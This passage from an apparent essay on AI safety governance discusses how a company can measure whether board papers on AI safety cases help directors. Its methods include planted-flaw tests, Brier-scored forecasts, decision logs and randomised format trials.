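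The company therefore needs stand-ins, such as non-executive directors of other companies, retired executives or business students. Testing with them can show whether a careful newcomer finds a flaw more easily in one format, and whether a paper is so confusing that hardly anyone finds the flaw. It cannot show what the company's own directors would do. Directors know the managers and may trust them too much. They read the paper late at night along with 20 other papers, and a director who notices a flaw still has to raise it in front of the chief executive. Stand-ins who have 40 minutes, a quiet room and instructions to look for problems will probably find more flaws than a board would. The difference in detection rates between formats is more likely to hold for the board than the rates themselves.

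A company can use the same test on the people who review its safety cases. It needs fewer readers, because it wants to know how much one team misses. Suppose a reviewer finds six of ten planted flaws, along with 12 real flaws nobody knew about. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer has found about 60% of them too, so there are about 20 in total and about eight remain. Real flaws are often subtler than planted ones, in which case more than eight remain. Reviewers have to know that the company runs such tests, and staff must remove the planted flaws before anyone else uses the document.

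### What one board can measure

A board cannot run a large experiment on itself, but it can collect better evidence than a satisfaction score.

**Judgments before and after reading.** Before the board papers arrive, each director writes down how she would vote, how likely she thinks it is that the safety argument is wrong, and why. She answers again after reading them, before talking to anyone. If all the answers stay the same, either the papers contained nothing new to the directors or the directors did not take them in. If the answers change, the company still has to find out whether they improved, since misleading papers change minds too. One check is to ask a reviewer who has read the full safety case how likely the argument is to be wrong, and see whether the directors' estimates have moved towards the reviewer's.

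**Forecasts scored later.** Directors can also estimate the chance of events that will be settled within a few months. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One director's invented forecasts for Model N might look like this:

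| Event by 30 September | Before reading | After reading | Happened? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get more than 38% on the laboratory test | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The study of the new attack is late | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Staff switch off a safeguard for more than a week | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.38** | **0.19** |

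The paper appears to have helped her, though three forecasts could easily have improved by luck. The company needs dozens of forecasts about many different events, because seven directors who forecast the same event will all be right or wrong for the same reason.

A director cannot improve her expected Brier score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of an event is *p* but writes *q*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Managers can influence some of the events, however, so the questions should include several about events that depend on outsiders.

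The company secretary keeps a **log of decisions the paper changed**. For each decision paper, it records what management first intended, what the board decided and which fact made the difference. The log should begin before the meeting, because otherwise it would miss changes management made during drafting. For example, the managers of Model N's developer might have intended to ask for a public release until the author wrote out the weak claims and the managers saw how little evidence supported them. They then recommended a release to vetted companies, and the board agreed.

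The log can also overstate the papers' influence, because people like to believe that their work mattered. The secretary can reduce this bias by asking managers what they intend to recommend before anybody starts writing, and keeping the dated answers. A year with no logged changes is a good reason to look at which papers could have changed anything, though it does not prove that the papers are useless, since the managers may have made sound proposals all year.

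To test whether a new format improves these measures, the chair could toss a coin before each meeting to choose the format for one important paper. This would be more reliable than switching once and comparing the years before and after, because many other things change over the same period. *The present and future of peer review* makes this point about scientific journals, and AI developers change even faster. With eight meetings a year, a clear answer would take several years, so companies would learn more quickly if they pooled their results.

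### Rare disasters, bad luck and writing to the measure

Catastrophes are too rare to show directly whether better papers prevent them. Suppose a poor paper leaves a company with a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 and a good paper halves it. By the formula above, researchers would need about 47,000 company-years for each kind of paper to detect the difference. The measures here therefore concern earlier steps, such as noticing a planted flaw. Similarly, Habli and colleagues would check engineers' understanding before counting accidents. This approach assumes that directors who notice more flaws will prevent more harm, which is plausible but which nobody has tested for AI.

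Good decisions can also end badly. In the 1,000-model example, a board that does everything right will still release ten unsafe models that the report failed to flag. If a board ignores every warning and releases the 135 flagged models, 95 of them will cause no harm. Shareholders or journalists who judged each board by one result would often blame the careful board and praise the reckless one. It is fairer to judge a decision by what the directors could have known at the time. An outsider can do this by reading the paper and the minutes without being told the outcome.

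Forecast scores are less affected by luck only because there are more forecasts to score. A director who gives an event a 10% chance may not have made a mistake if it happens, but if events she gives a 10% chance happen four times out of ten, she is underestimating their probability.

Finally, authors may write to score well on these measures, just as managers can game the targets in a regular safety report. If a scoring tool rates the paper, they may polish the executive summary whether or not it contains the bad news. If directors answer five questions after reading, authors will learn to print the five answers in bold. A company can make this harder by having the reviewer write the questions from the full safety case after the paper is final, and by changing the planted flaws every time. It should also not tie authors' pay to the results, because an author who loses money when directors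 misunderstand her paper has a reason to leave out the parts that are hard to understand, and on AI risk those are often the important parts.
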